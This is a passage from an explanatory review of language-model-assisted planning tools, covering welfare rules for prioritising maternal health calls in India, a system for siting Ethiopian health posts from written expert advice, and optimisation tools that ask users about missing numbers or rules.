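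How the system interprets an instruction still depends on the language model, which writes the scoring formulas. In the published sample for a request to focus on young mothers, the model's formula rewards feature 7. The list in the same prompt defines that feature as schooling that ended between sixth and ninth grade, not age. This could be a misprint in the paper. But if the system used such a formula to measure "young", it would score all 20 candidates against the wrong group, and no rule for combining the scores could correct that.

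### Three rules, three winners

The system offers three rules. The utilitarian rule picks the candidate with the largest sum of scores, the Nash rule the one with the largest product, and the egalitarian rule the one whose lowest score is highest. Suppose that three candidates produce these percentage gains:

| Candidate | Gain for low-income women | Gain for older women | Sum | Product | Lower gain |
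| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 30 | 2 | 32 | 60 | 2 |
| B | 22 | 9 | 31 | 198 | 9 |
| C | 14 | 12 | 26 | 168 | 12 |

The utilitarian rule picks A, the Nash rule picks B and the egalitarian rule picks C. If B were not available, the Nash rule would also pick C.

All three belong to one family, the generalized means. For two gains $x$ and $y$, the family is

$$f_p(x,y) = \left(\frac{x^p + y^p}{2}\right)^{1/p}$$

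At $p=1$ this is the ordinary average, which ranks candidates as the sum does. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the square root of the product, and as $p$ falls towards minus infinity it becomes the smaller of the two gains. Lowering $p$ therefore gives more weight to the group that gains less. The winner between A and C changes at a $p$ of about 0.63. Users can also give the clauses different weights, but then they again have to choose a number.

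The name "utilitarian" can mislead because it normally suggests adding up benefits to people, while this rule adds up percentages. In one published outcome table, women aged 51 to 60 contribute about 11 points of engagement and women in the lowest income bracket about 127. If the yardsticks measure engagement in those two brackets, a 10% gain is worth about 1 point for the older women and 13 for the poor women, but the rule counts both gains equally.

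The word "egalitarian" could easily cause more confusion. A health worker might expect this rule to help the worst-off women, but it only raises the lower of the two groups' scores. The scores measure change, so a group gets no extra weight for having had little contact with health workers before. The worst-off women may not belong to either group. The rule would also choose gains of 14 and 12 percentage points over gains of 60 and 11, giving up 46 points for one group so that the other gains one more.

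### How much a scoring error can cost

The simulated scores are imperfect, so Verma, Boehmer and colleagues proved a limit on the damage. Suppose that every measured score lies between $\alpha$ times and $1/\alpha$ times the true score. Call the truly best candidate in the pool $R^*$ and the one that wins on the measured scores $\tilde{R}$, and write $f$ for welfare under the chosen rule using true scores and $\tilde{f}$ for the same thing using measured scores. Then

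$$f(\tilde{R}) \;\ge\; \alpha \tilde{f}(\tilde{R}) \;\ge\; \alpha \tilde{f}(R^*) \;\ge\; \alpha^2 f(R^*)$$

The middle step holds because $\tilde{R}$ won on the measured scores. The loss is therefore at most $1-\alpha^2$ of the best achievable welfare. With $\alpha = 0.9$, this is $1 - 0.81 = 0.19$, so the winner delivers at least 81% of the best candidate's welfare. The worst case occurs when the software scores the best candidate too low and another too high. If it measures a true 100 as 90 and a true 81 also as 90, the two tie and it may pick the worse one.

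The guarantee compares the winner only with the other 19 candidates, all of which could be poor. It also requires positive scores, but a candidate that harms a favoured group has a negative score for that group. Negative scores can make the Nash rule choose a harmful candidate over a beneficial one. For example, losses of 10% for both groups have a product of 100, while gains of 8% and 9% have a product of 72. The software therefore needs some safeguard before multiplying.

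Measuring change also magnifies errors. Suppose a group earns 100 points under the fixed objective and 110 under a candidate, but the simulator estimates the second figure as 105. That estimate is off by less than 5%, but it halves the gain from 10 points to 5. So $\alpha$ is 0.5, and the guarantee allows a loss of 75%.

### The simulated test

Verma, Boehmer and colleagues simulated 12-week programmes, each with 2,100 women and 210 calls a week. They took the women's age, income and education from ARMMAN's records, along with estimates of how their listening changes when nobody calls. The records contain too few live calls to estimate the effect of a call reliably, so the researchers generated those effects artificially.

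The researchers made the effect of a call depend on age, education and income, the same three features that the requests mention. In one of the three datasets, age had a weight of 10, education 1 and income minus 1.5. In another, education had the weight of 10. The weights they chose therefore partly determined how sharply the favoured groups competed and how much was lost by favouring them. The design is useful for comparing methods under different conditions, but it can't show how large the conflict is in the real programme.

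The 12 requests covered every pairing of two features, each either "high" or "low", such as high age with low income. The researchers ran each method on all 12 requests in 15 simulated programmes, which gave 180 results per method. To measure success, they first counted only the lowest or highest bracket as "low" or "high", then repeated the analysis with two brackets and with three. The table shows the average change in engagement relative to the fixed objective. The new system's results use the simulation-based scorer.

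| Method | Sum for both groups, one bracket | Sum, two brackets | Sum, three brackets | Group that did worse, one bracket |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision-Language Model | 6.2% | −0.5% | −8.7% | −5.3% |
| New system, utilitarian | 21.5% | 10.6% | −3.4% | 2.2% |
| New system, Nash | 20.6% | 10.2% | −4.4% | 2.1% |
| New system, egalitarian | 11.5% | 7.9% | −0.4% | 2.1% |

The new system clearly does better than the old one. On the strictest reading, it also turns an average loss for the less-favoured group into a small gain. Verma, Boehmer and colleagues describe the trends as very similar on all three readings, but this is true only of the comparison between the two systems. With three brackets, the favoured groups end up worse off on average than if no instruction had been given.

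This is probably because the three lowest income brackets can include almost everyone. In the published outcome table mentioned above, they account for about 85% of all engagement. A formula that concentrates on the very poorest women takes calls away from many others whom a health worker might also call low-income. Nobody asked health workers which of these groups they would have meant.

The egalitarian rule also did not reliably help the group that did worse. On the strictest reading, it roughly halved the total gain compared with the utilitarian rule and left that group no better off. It protected the group better on the wider readings, where the average loss was 2.0% instead of 4.4% when three brackets counted. A plausible reason the rule did not always help is that it raises the lower score on the language model's yardsticks, which may define the groups differently from the final test.

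Simulation seems to matter more than the choice of rule. Verma, Boehmer and colleagues write that the version that needs less computation, in which a language model rates the candidates, still beats the older methods, but the detailed results are less clear. Its total gain was 8.7% with the utilitarian rule, slightly above the Decision-Language Model's 6.2%, but it had a loss of 0.7% with the Nash rule. The new system also has more to choose from, since it picks from all 20 candidates at the end, while the Decision-Language Model picks from four at a time.

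### What happens to everyone else

A request can also move calls between groups it doesn't mention. In one simulation, the Decision-Language Model handled a request to prioritize low-income women, and engagement rose among them but fell among highly educated women. The health worker hadn't asked for that drop and might not notice it.

The new system lets users address side effects by adding clauses to their instructions. For a feature such as education, a user can add "do not change the utility distribution", where "utility" means engagement. The software then compares how each candidate spreads engagement across the education brackets with the spread under the fixed objective. It measures the difference by the earth mover's distance, which is the amount of engagement that would have to move between brackets to make the two spreads match, multiplied by how far it would have to move.

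Verma, Boehmer and colleagues tested this with the 12 two-group requests and six single-group requests. To help the Decision-Language Model avoid side effects, they explained the problem in its prompt and included the results under the fixed objective for comparison.

| Method | Change for the favoured groups | Unintended shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision-Language Model, priorities only | 6.8% | 0.302 |
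| Decision-Language Model, also told to avoid side effects | −0.25% | 0.276 |
| New system, priorities only | 13.1% | 0.316 |
| New system, also scoring side effects | 15.4% | 0.099 |

Telling the Decision-Language Model to avoid side effects barely reduced them and wiped out the gain for the favoured groups, leaving a change of −0.25%, which is indistinguishable from zero. A health worker who adds a sensible caution to the instruction could therefore get less of the benefit they wanted and almost no reduction in side effects. The new system cut the unintended shift by more than two-thirds without hurting the favoured groups.

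The favoured groups unexpectedly did slightly better when the system had an extra goal to meet, though the difference between 13.1% and 15.4% is small enough to be chance. Or the check for side effects may filter out mistranslated formulas. For example, a formula for "young mothers" that actually rewards schooling would cause a large shift in education and so score badly.

Smaller shifts aren't always better, because the extra clause preserves the spread of engagement that the fixed objective produces, and that spread may already leave some women badly served.

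Favouring some women also reduces engagement overall. When the instructions gave only priorities, total engagement fell by 6.2% under the Decision-Language Model and by 5.4% under the new system. Adding a clause to maximize total engagement reduced the new system's loss to 3.9%, but it also reduced the favoured groups' gain from 13.1% to 8.9%. When the system scored side effects and total engagement together, the favoured groups gained 11.5% and total engagement fell by the same 3.9%.

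### Who picks the rule

The new system gives a health worker more control than one that leaves the whole decision to a language model. The worker can see how each candidate treats each group and which rule selected the winner. But the worker first has to choose between "utilitarian", "Nash" and "egalitarian", and these labels give little indication of which women will get calls. The paper reports only simulations, in which no health worker chose a rule or judged the resulting calls.

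Studies of similar tasks give some reason for doubt. In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (2020), Saha, Schumann and colleagues tested whether members of the US public understood formal fairness rules. In the first survey, 147 people read a rule requiring equal rates of job offers or awards for men and women, and correctly answered an average of 6.2 out of nine questions about what it implied. Those who said they had relied on their own ideas of fairness instead of the stated rule averaged 4.9.

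A second survey, with 349 people and four hiring rules, found that those who understood a rule less well tended to object to it less. If the same holds for welfare rules, a lack of complaints from health workers would be poor evidence that they understand what they have chosen.

Even people who understand the question may want a rule that isn't on the list. In *What is the public's social welfare function?*, Layard and Oparina (2026) asked 2,068 UK adults how valuable it is to raise someone's life satisfaction by one point, depending on where that person starts. They set the value of going from 2 to 3 on the ten-point scale at 100, and the median answer for going from 9 to 10 was 49. Fitted to the same family of rules, the typical answers correspond to a $p$ of about 0.52, roughly halfway between the utilitarian and Nash rules.

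About a third of respondents gave the question one of the two lowest marks for making sense. Those who said it made no sense at all showed no aversion to inequality, while those who understood it well showed more than average. This difference could change which of the three invented candidates above gets called. The typical answers would favour B, with gains of 22 and 9, while those of the most confused respondents would favour A, with gains of 30 and 2. This is only an illustration, since the survey asked about levels of life satisfaction, not percentage gains in listening. Layard and Oparina note that a study using gambles found much stronger aversion to inequality, so the result depends heavily on how researchers ask.

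A later method from the same research group, *VORTEX* (Xiong and Tambe, 2025), is meant to spare users this choice. It keeps the original objective and has a language model add small bonuses for favoured groups, which the model adjusts after seeing the simulated results. The researchers present this as a way to steer decisions in plain language without setting trade-off weights. But their prompt tells the language model to aim for a 50% share of calls for the favoured group and suggests bonuses between −0.02 and 0.02. The researchers chose those numbers, which work much like weights. The prompt also determines how "and" is interpreted, because bonuses for different features are always added together.

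In Xiong and Tambe's simulation of 800 invented mothers, a request to favour low-income women raised that group's share of calls from 22% to 75%, well past the target. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the process ends at a point on the Pareto frontier. The proof doesn't determine which point, which is the main thing a user needs to know when two groups have competing claims.

A more promising idea is to let people choose between outcomes. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) observe that decision-makers struggle to pick $p$ and that small changes in it can sometimes produce very different policies. Their software computes a short menu of policies that includes a close-to-best option for any $p$ the user might have wanted. A health worker could then compare charts of how each policy treats women of different ages and levels of education,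 without knowing what a Nash rule is.

In a test on ARMMAN data, a single policy achieved at least 92% of the best possible welfare at every $p$ the researchers checked, and a menu of seven achieved practically 100%. The choice between policies still matters, because policies with similar welfare scores can serve different women. In the invented example, A and B have almost the same utilitarian total, but older women gain 2% under one and 9% under the other. Kim, Moondra and colleagues tested how well their menus covered the possible rules, but did not test whether health workers could use a menu to find the policy they wanted.

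## Choosing health posts in Ethiopia from written expert advice

A health post in the wrong place stays there for years, much longer than the week that a bad call list lasts in the Indian programme. Ethiopia has about 15,500 health posts, and Abate (2025) reports that 42,000 extension workers provide care in them. Many posts can do little for a seriously ill patient. Capital Ethiopia (2026) describes an extension worker who for years had to refer patients to a better-equipped facility after they had travelled four hours to reach her.

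The Ministry of Health plans to build or upgrade more than 2,000 "comprehensive" posts, which also handle births, postnatal care and chronic disease. In *Optimizing Health Coverage in Ethiopia*, Choo, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025) put the cost of each at 300,000 to 400,000 US dollars, excluding staff and equipment. They count 260 in operation and 183 under construction, so planners have to decide which places get one first.

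Officials often know things about these places that no dataset records, such as which roads are passable or which communities distrust each other. *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia* (Trabelsi, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that expert judgment and negotiation still dominate the final decisions, and that much of this knowledge exists only in words. Its LEG framework (short for "Large language model and Extended Greedy") combines written advice with a count of the people each plan would reach. The researchers developed it with the Ethiopian Public Health Institute and the ministry. In real use, officials would be the specifiers and rural residents the affected people, but in the published test a language model wrote all the advice.

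### Counting the people within reach

LEG's measured objective is coverage, the number of people who can walk to a suitable facility within two hours. The software divides a region into small squares, each with a population forecast for 2026, and adds up the forecasts for the squares within reach of at least one post.

Suppose four villages along a road have 2,000, 3,000, 3,000 and 2,000 people, and the budget pays for two health posts. The numbers are invented.

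| Site | Villages within reach | People reached by this post alone | People added if Middle already has a post |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| West | first and second | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Middle | second and third | 6,000 | – |
| East | third and fourth | 5,000 | 2,000 |

A post at West adds fewer people once Middle has one, because the two sites share a village. Coverage always has diminishing returns like this. Adding a post to a plan never gains more people than adding it to only part of that plan. Mathematicians call this property submodularity.

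The greedy method repeatedly picks the site that adds the most people. Here it picks Middle and then either of the others, for a total of 8,000. The best plan is West and East, which reaches 10,000. Checking every plan would find the best one, but there are more than $10^{41}$ ways to place 20 posts among 1,000 candidate squares. The greedy method is fast, and a classic theorem shows that it always achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

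A planner's suggestion can improve on the greedy plan even when the only goal is coverage. If a planner insists on West, the greedy method picks East next, which gives the best plan. Choo and colleagues found cases like this when they compared the comprehensive posts that regional planners had already built with the same number of posts chosen by the greedy method. The greedy plans consistently covered more people than the planners' plans. But in 25 districts, the best plan kept some of the planners' sites and used the greedy method for the rest. In one district, this combination covered about 2% more people than the greedy plan and about 20% more than the planners' plan.

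These decisions are valuable evidence because real planners made them, but the planners may not have been trying to maximize coverage. They could have chosen a remote site because women there give birth without a midwife. The combined method keeps a planner's site only if doing so raises coverage, so it gives no weight to such reasons. LEG is an attempt to take them into account.

### From advice to sites

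The Decision-Language Model turns a command into a reward formula. In LEG, the language model directly sets how many posts each district gets, without a reward formula.

A run starts with the greedy plan for the whole region. The language model receives the advice and each district's name, population, existing coverage, and number of posts under this plan. It may then move one or two posts between districts. A "guided" greedy step chooses the squares for the posts, following the new district numbers as far as its settings allow. The language model then compares the new plan with the previous one and writes instructions for improving it, which the software adds to the next prompt. The main test repeated this for ten rounds.

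An official can check "three posts for this district" much more easily than a line of Python. But the advice can affect only these district totals. If an official writes that floods cut off the eastern half of a district every year, the language model can give the district fewer posts, but it can't move a post to the western half. The greedy step chooses the square without using the advice. This is a serious limitation, because knowledge of terrain is one of the main reasons Trabelsi and colleagues give for consulting officials.

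The language model also receives no health figures. If the advice is to favour districts with poor maternal care, the model has to identify them from their names, using whatever its training data included about them.

The prompt is to improve both agreement with the advice and coverage, but it doesn't specify how much of one to give up for the other. In the paper's small example, the advice is to place at least two posts in District A. The language model does this in the first round, then moves one post to District B in the second, which adds 3 units of coverage but violates the advice. A later round might move it back. But the software returns the last plan, not the best one, so if the run stopped after the second round, the final plan would not follow the advice, even though the first plan did.

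In a published sample of the feedback, the language model judged a new plan better on coverage because the plan served 14 districts instead of 12. But coverage is supposed to mean people within two hours' walk of a health post, and a plan can serve more districts while reaching fewer people.

### How far advice can override coverage

LEG has two controls, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, each between 0 and 1, that limit how much coverage can be lost by following the advice. For each post, the guided step finds the site that would add the most people anywhere and the best site within the language model's remaining target districts. The software uses the advised site if it would add at least $\beta$ times as many people as the best site anywhere. Otherwise, it overrides the advice and uses the best site. $\alpha$ sets the share of posts that must go through this test. Once those posts are placed, the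 software follows the advice for the rest.

The paper's running example has three posts, with $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\beta = 0.5$. Three times $\alpha$ is 0.75, which rounds up to one, so only the first post needs the test. The language model proposes putting all three posts in district 1. The gains can be read as thousands of people.

| Post | Best gain anywhere | Best gain in district 1 | What the software does |
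| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 10 | 4 | Overrides the advice, since 4 is less than half of 10 |
| Second | 8 | 4 | Follows the advice |
| Third | 8 | 3 | Follows the advice |

The plan reaches 10 + 4 + 3 = 17 thousand people, and district 1 gets two of the three posts it was meant to have. If $\alpha$ were 1, the test would also apply to the third post, which would fail because 3 is less than half of 8. Coverage would rise to 22 thousand, but district 1 would get only one post. If $\beta$ were 0.4 and $\alpha$ stayed at 0.25, the first post would barely pass. District 1 would then get all three posts, and the plan would reach at most 12 thousand people.

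The two controls together produce a guarantee. Take the gap between the current plan's coverage and that of the best plan with $b$ posts. Building all $b$ sites of the best plan would close the gap, so at least one of them must close $1/b$ of it. A post that has gone through the test therefore closes at least $\beta/b$ of the gap, whether the advice or the override chose it. The remaining posts can't reduce coverage. Repeating the argument for every tested post gives

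$$\frac{\text{coverage of the plan}}{\text{best possible coverage}} \;\ge\; 1-\left(1-\frac{\beta}{b}\right)^{\lceil \alpha b\rceil} \;\ge\; 1-e^{-\alpha\beta}$$

where $\lceil \alpha b\rceil$ is the number of tested posts.

| $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Guaranteed share of the best coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 39% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 12% |
| 0 | 1 | 0% |

The 63% in the first row is the ordinary greedy guarantee, and at that setting the advice can only break ties. Any setting that gives officials real influence has a weaker guarantee. The second and third rows have the same guarantee but use advice very differently. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 and $\beta$ at 1, the greedy method places the first half of the posts and the advice guides the rest. With the values swapped, the advice can guide the placement of any post, as long as the chosen site adds at least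 half as many people as the best one.

Trabelsi and colleagues intend Ethiopian stakeholders to set these controls and expect regions to choose different values. This brings back the problem that plain-language instructions were meant to solve, because an official who can't express local knowledge as a formula must now choose two numbers. The percentages could also mislead, since a guarantee of 39% sounds alarming but describes the worst case, and actual plans may do much better.

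### A test without officials

Trabelsi and colleagues tested LEG on Afar, Somali and Benishangul-Gumuz, three regions with widely varying terrain and population density. The published prompts specify a budget of 20 posts, which would cost an estimated 6 to 8 million dollars to build.

The researchers first compared two kinds of feedback between rounds: comments and instructions written by the language model, and numbers. Written feedback led to notably higher agreement with the advice in all three regions, while numeric feedback led to slightly higher coverage. The two differed most in Benishangul-Gumuz.

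Judging by the published prompts, though, the numeric version also told the language model in words to weigh each piece of advice, and mainly lacked the separate step in which the model writes comments. The improvement could therefore come from having the model consider the advice a second time, rather than from the feedback being verbal.

Trabelsi and colleagues ran this comparison with $\alpha$ at 0 and $\beta$ at 1, where the coverage guarantee is zero. They write that both versions consistently met the guarantee, but a plan that reached nobody would also have met it.

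On the published charts, the plans extended coverage to very roughly 500,000 to 800,000 more people in Afar, up to about 300,000 in Benishangul-Gumuz and up to about 1.6 million in Somali. So coverage did not collapse even without a guaranteed minimum. This is probably because each run started from the greedy plan, the prompt asked for coverage as well as agreement, and the software still picked the best squares within each district. These features help, but none of them limits how much coverage a plan can lose.

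In a second experiment, the researchers kept $\beta$ at 1 and raised $\alpha$ in steps. As expected, coverage generally rose and agreement with the advice fell. In Afar, moving $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.25 made little difference to coverage. None of the reported experiments used a $\beta$ below 1, so they didn't test the more flexible kind of limit, which allows the advice to be followed whenever doing so lowers coverage only slightly.

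The larger problem is that a language model wrote the advice. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 20 sentences, five from each of four imaginary experts, with deliberate contradictions. The same model then wrote the Python function that scored each plan's agreement with those sentences, from 0 to 1. A smaller model from the same family, Gemini 2.5 Flash, made the allocations and wrote the feedback. The scores therefore measure how consistently related language models interpret text that one of them wrote, not whether LEG carries out what an Ethiopian official meant.

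If both models misinterpret a phrase in the same way, the score goes up. For example, both might take "remote districts" to mean those farthest from the capital, while an official means those without an all-weather road. The invented advice also seems easier to score than what officials might write. According to the sample feedback's summary, one sentence was a request for at least three posts in every zone, which software can check by counting. A warning about floods or a local dispute would be much harder to score.

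The scoring function also settles disagreements between the experts. Trabelsi and colleagues define total agreement as a sum over the set of advice sentences $A$:

$$g(S)=\sum_{a\in A} g_a(h(S))$$

Here $h(S)$ lists the number of posts that plan $S$ gives each district, and $g_a$ measures how well those numbers satisfy sentence $a$. The test used four imaginary experts with five sentences each. If every sentence counts equally, a plan that satisfies three experts completely and ignores the fourth scores 15 out of 20, the same as a plan that satisfies everyone three-quarters of the way. Outside the test, an official could also gain influence by writing more sentences, since real officials are unlikely to all write the same number.

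Coverage fell in all three regions as agreement rose. Trabelsi and colleagues justify the loss by the knowledge that human experts add, such as which districts have poor health. That is a good reason to accept lower coverage in practice, but not in this test, where no human expert provided any knowledge.

Simulated advice is still useful for testing whether the software runs, how the controls behave and whether contradictions break it. Researchers can test separately whether simulated advice can replace human experts. *Context-aware LLMs for healthcare requirements engineering*, for instance, examines when language models come close to the requirements human experts give for health software. A fairer test of LEG would have regional officials write the advice and then choose between the resulting plans without knowing which method produced each.

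### Who gains from a floor on coverage

A hard floor on coverage limits the damage if the language model misreads the advice, or if an official uses the advice to steer posts towards a home district. In either case, the software keeps the total number of people served from falling below a set level. It does this without having to detect the error, which is useful because misreadings of ordinary language are hard to detect.

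LEG's floor is loose, however. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 and $\beta$ at 1, it allows a plan to lose 61% of the best possible coverage. A stricter floor would be easy to add, because the software already computes the greedy plan. It could reject any final plan that covers fewer than 90% as many people as the greedy one. Since the greedy plan is guaranteed 63% of the best coverage, this rule would guarantee about 57%, whatever the advice. Officials would probably find "you may give up one person in ten" easier to judge than a value of $\alpha$.

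But any such floor favours places where many people live close together. In the running example, the software overrode the advice because a post in district 1 would reach 4,000 people instead of 10,000. It would have done the same if district 1 had no midwife and district 2 had several, because the test accounts only for the number of people reached, not for any reason to serve fewer. In Trabelsi and colleagues' maps of part of Afar, the plan that gave more weight to coverage also expanded towards denser clusters.

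Choo and colleagues simulated five years of planning for coverage alone, with 12 new posts a year in Afar, 10 in Benishangul-Gumuz and 30 in Somali. At least one district in each region received no new posts, although Afar, for example, got 60 posts for about 30 districts.

Coverage can also overstate how well a post serves the people it counts. The two-hour limit is based on estimated walking times across the terrain, so a woman in labour or a patient on a stretcher is counted as served even though the journey may take them far longer.

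One remedy is to set guarantees for individual districts as well as for total coverage. Choo and colleagues gave each district a target share of the new posts, based either on how many women gave birth at home without help or on how few received postnatal care. Plans with these targets came closer to the intended shares than plans for coverage alone, and the resulting loss of coverage shrank as budgets grew. With a small budget, the two guarantees compete directly. Twenty posts would leave at least 50 of Somali's roughly 70 districts without a new post under any plan, and someone still has to decide which ones.

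## Scheduling and planning tools that ask about missing details

Officials using the Ethiopian system would write their advice once, and the software would decide whatever the advice didn't specify. A tool can also ask the person who wrote the request a question, or show them a draft plan for feedback. Lawless and colleagues tried using draft plans for meeting scheduling in *I Want It That Way* (2024). Office workers stated their constraints in words, and a language model turned these into formal conditions. A constraint solver, which searches for options that satisfy a list of conditions, then proposed meeting times.

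Lawless and colleagues started from the idea that people often form their preferences while a system is asking about them. Their project combined a diary study of office workers' preferences for scheduling meetings, a test of how well the software performed, and a user study in which people tried a prototype. Ceyhan (2026) notes in *ParetoChat* that users of the scheduler could revise their requests after inspecting a proposed solution.

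Suppose a manager types "find an hour with Priya this week, but not on Friday", and the solver offers Tuesday at 8:30. The manager replies that she takes her son to school then. She has always had this rule but hadn't thought to type it, and the solver could not have inferred it from her request. But a proposal only brings out the preferences it violates. If the solver had offered Wednesday at 2, the school run would not have come up until another week.

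A bad meeting time is obvious to the person who has to attend, but flaws in a production or staffing plan are harder to see. The person who asked for the plan also may not know which details the software needs. Several systems from 2026 are built for such users.

### Asking for missing numbers

*SAILOR* (Sadeghi, Smith and Del Rey Fernández, 2026) assumes that the user has described the structure of a problem but left out some of its numbers, such as a cost or a capacity. A language model translates the description into code for an optimizer. The code can't run with numbers missing, so the model guesses them. The software then compares the numbers in the code with those in the user's text and treats any it can't find there as a guess to ask about.

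For each guess, the software assumes that the true value lies between a hundredth of the guess and a hundred times the guess. It scores each possible question $q$ by

$$\text{score}(q) = \Delta H(q)\,(0.5 + 0.5\,s)$$

where $\Delta H(q)$ is how much uncertainty the answer should remove and $s$, between 0 and 1, is how much the number matters. To estimate $s$, the software changes the number, solves the problem again and looks mainly at how far the best achievable total moves. After each answer it corrects the code and solves again.

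One of the paper's examples is a factory whose description omits the penalty for late delivery of a product called food II. A worker makes 6 kg of it an hour and earns 360 yuan for a 40-hour week or 540 yuan for a 60-hour week. Suppose, in a case invented here, that the factory will be 120 kg short this week but has spare time next week. One worker's overtime would cover the shortfall for an extra 180 yuan, so delivering late would be cheaper only if the total penalty were less than that.

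| Penalty per kg | Cost of overtime | Cost of delivering late | Cheaper plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 yuan (the true value) | 180 yuan | 72 yuan | Deliver late |
| 1.4 yuan | 180 yuan | 168 yuan | Deliver late |
| 2 yuan | 180 yuan | 240 yuan | Overtime |

If the language model guesses 2 yuan, the code runs without error, but the factory spends 108 yuan more than it needs to. The direct question is "What is the penalty per kilogram for delivering food II late?" But the plan changes only at 1.5 yuan, so asking "Is it more or less than 1.5 yuan?" would be enough to choose the plan, and a planner who has forgotten the exact figure could probably still answer. SAILOR can ask such questions, but it splits the range of possible values at points such as the midpoint, which may not be where the plan changes.

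The check for guesses could also miss a guess that matches a number in the user's description. The factory's description gives a penalty of 0.5 yuan for food I. If the language model guessed 0.5 for food II as well, the software could mistake that for a number the user had supplied and never ask about it.

To test the system, Sadeghi and colleagues took 1,723 complete problems from seven existing collections and had a language model hide influential numbers behind phrases such as "a certain wage". A program that knew the original numbers answered the system's questions in place of a user. The system succeeded if it reached the same best total as the original problem, to within 0.01%. Depending on the collection, it succeeded on 27.0% to 87.6% of problems when it asked questions, and on 5.6% to 34.2% when it kept its first guesses. It needed an average of 1.4 to 5.7 questions per problem.

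These results show that asking helps when the answers are perfect. When asked whether a value was above or below a threshold, the simulated user answered and also gave the exact value. The version with questions could also let the language model refine its remaining guesses after each answer, so the gain doesn't come from the questions alone.

Ranking questions by importance made almost no difference. The average success rate across the seven collections was 66.4% with the solver's estimates of importance and 66.1% without them. The test should have favoured the ranking, because the researchers used much the same calculation to choose which numbers to hide. It probably made little difference because the software could ask up to 30 questions and rarely needed more than a few, so it usually asked everything it needed to, whatever the order. The order would matter more if a planner were willing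 to answer only two questions. The released software leaves the estimates off by default.

Translation quality mattered far more. Replacing the language model with a weaker one, GPT-4o mini, cut success from 87.6% to 44.4% on one collection and from 64.3% to 9.5% on another. On the hardest collection, the system succeeded only 46.0% of the time even when it had the full description. Most of those failures probably come from getting the structure wrong, which users can't fix by answering a question about a number.

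### Asking about the structure

In *Ask Before You Optimize*, Ge, Lin and colleagues (2026) remove rules from problem descriptions but keep the numbers. A description might include a demand of 1,000 units but not whether the factory must meet it in full or may deliver some of it later, or a courier's stops but not whether the courier has to return to the start. Each answer leads to a different formulation. Ge and colleagues call a description complete only if every plausible way of filling its gaps leads to the same formulation, and they want software to have a complete description before it writes any code.

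The benchmark has 100 planning problems with 178 withheld facts about goals, rules and assumptions. A language model plays the user and answers only the question it is asked. The software decides when it has asked enough, and a run succeeds if it has asked about every important withheld fact by then. Vague questions such as "Is there anything else I should know?" earn no credit. This is stricter than a real conversation, where a planner might answer such a question by mentioning the missing rule.

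The researchers' method, InterOPT, keeps a running list of gaps in the description. At each turn it drafts three questions about the open gaps and picks one. The researchers compared it with plain questioning and with several adaptations of earlier systems, including the interview stage of a tool called ORPilot. The user replied in free text in some tests, and in others chose from three suggested answers or wrote a correction. A silent assumption is a withheld fact that the software treated as settled without checking.

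| Method | Replies | Found every important fact | Questions per run | Silent assumptions per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain questioning | Free text | 47.2% | 3.2 | 0.68 |
| ORPilot interview | Free text | 58.3% | 4.9 | 0.27 |
| InterOPT | Free text | 53.8% | 4.8 | 0.56 |
| Plain questioning | Suggested answers | 50.6% | 2.4 | 0.69 |
| InterOPT | Suggested answers | 67.5% | 10.0 | 0.37 |

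InterOPT has the best result in the table, but it asked about four times as many questions as plain questioning. With free-text replies, the older interview method did better. All the results in the table come from DeepSeek V4 Pro. Switching to Opus-4.8, a stronger language model, raised plain questioning to 58.3% in both settings, which helped about as much as using a better method.

The main difficulty was deciding when to stop asking questions. With free-text replies, InterOPT signaled that it was ready in 98.8% of runs, but according to an audit, it stopped too early in 40.6% of all runs. A planner who sees the software move on to the plan will naturally assume that it has all the details it needs.

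Choosing a suggested answer is quicker than writing one, but the suggestions can lead people towards a wrong answer. In an audit of 1,129 multiple-choice questions, 132 (about 12%) had no correct answer among their three suggestions. The simulated user always noticed and wrote a correction, but a busy person might pick the closest option, especially after answering several other questions.

The benchmark also stops before the software writes a formula. It measures whether the software asked about the right things, so a score of 67.5% doesn't mean that 67.5% of the resulting plans would be correct.

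### Code that runs but solves the wrong problem

A tool can turn even a complete description into the wrong formula. Optimizers report errors when code is broken or no plan satisfies every condition, but they can't detect that a formula means something other than what the user wrote. A non-expert has little chance of finding such a mistake by reading the code.

*VERISIMPL* (Abdul Rahman, Andrade Cuellar and colleagues, 2026) looks for these errors by breaking the formula into small cases that a language model can judge. In one example, a timber company's warehouse holds 200,000 units, but the code wrongly divides this by 10,000 and so allows a stock of only 20. The solver uses the code to produce cases just inside, at and just outside the limit, such as stocks of 19, 20 and 21. A language model then reads the original description, without the code, and judges whether each case is allowed.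 It accepts a stock of 21, which the code forbids, and the disagreement reveals the error.

A second check covers the goal. The solver finds the best plan according to the code. The software then hides one of the values, such as the total profit, and the language model has to work it out from the description and the rest of the plan. The timber code charged several times for storing the same stock, so its profit differed from the one the language model calculated. Adding up the profit of a given plan is much easier for a language model than finding the best plan from scratch.

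The system writes up to ten versions of the code and keeps the one that does best on the checks. With GPT-4o as the language model, average accuracy across four benchmarks rose from 56.6% to 65.5%. Programs that passed every check were right 91.5% of the time on average. But only 34.2% of the correct answers passed every check, so a user who trusted only those programs would have to inspect or discard most of the correct ones. With another language model, R1, those two figures were 78.5% and 23.0%.

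The checks fail when the language model repeats the code's misreading of the description. In one problem, a pet-food company wants to maximize its profit from two products, but the code left out the cost of grain and meat. It recommended 50,000 packs of one product and 100,000 of the other. At the published prices and processing costs, that plan earns $307,500 before subtracting the cost of 400,000 pounds of grain and 300,000 pounds of meat. In one run, the language model calculated the profit correctly and caught the mistake. In another, it left out the same costs, and the program passed. The checks are also poor at finding requirements that the code omits entirely, because the test cases come from the code.

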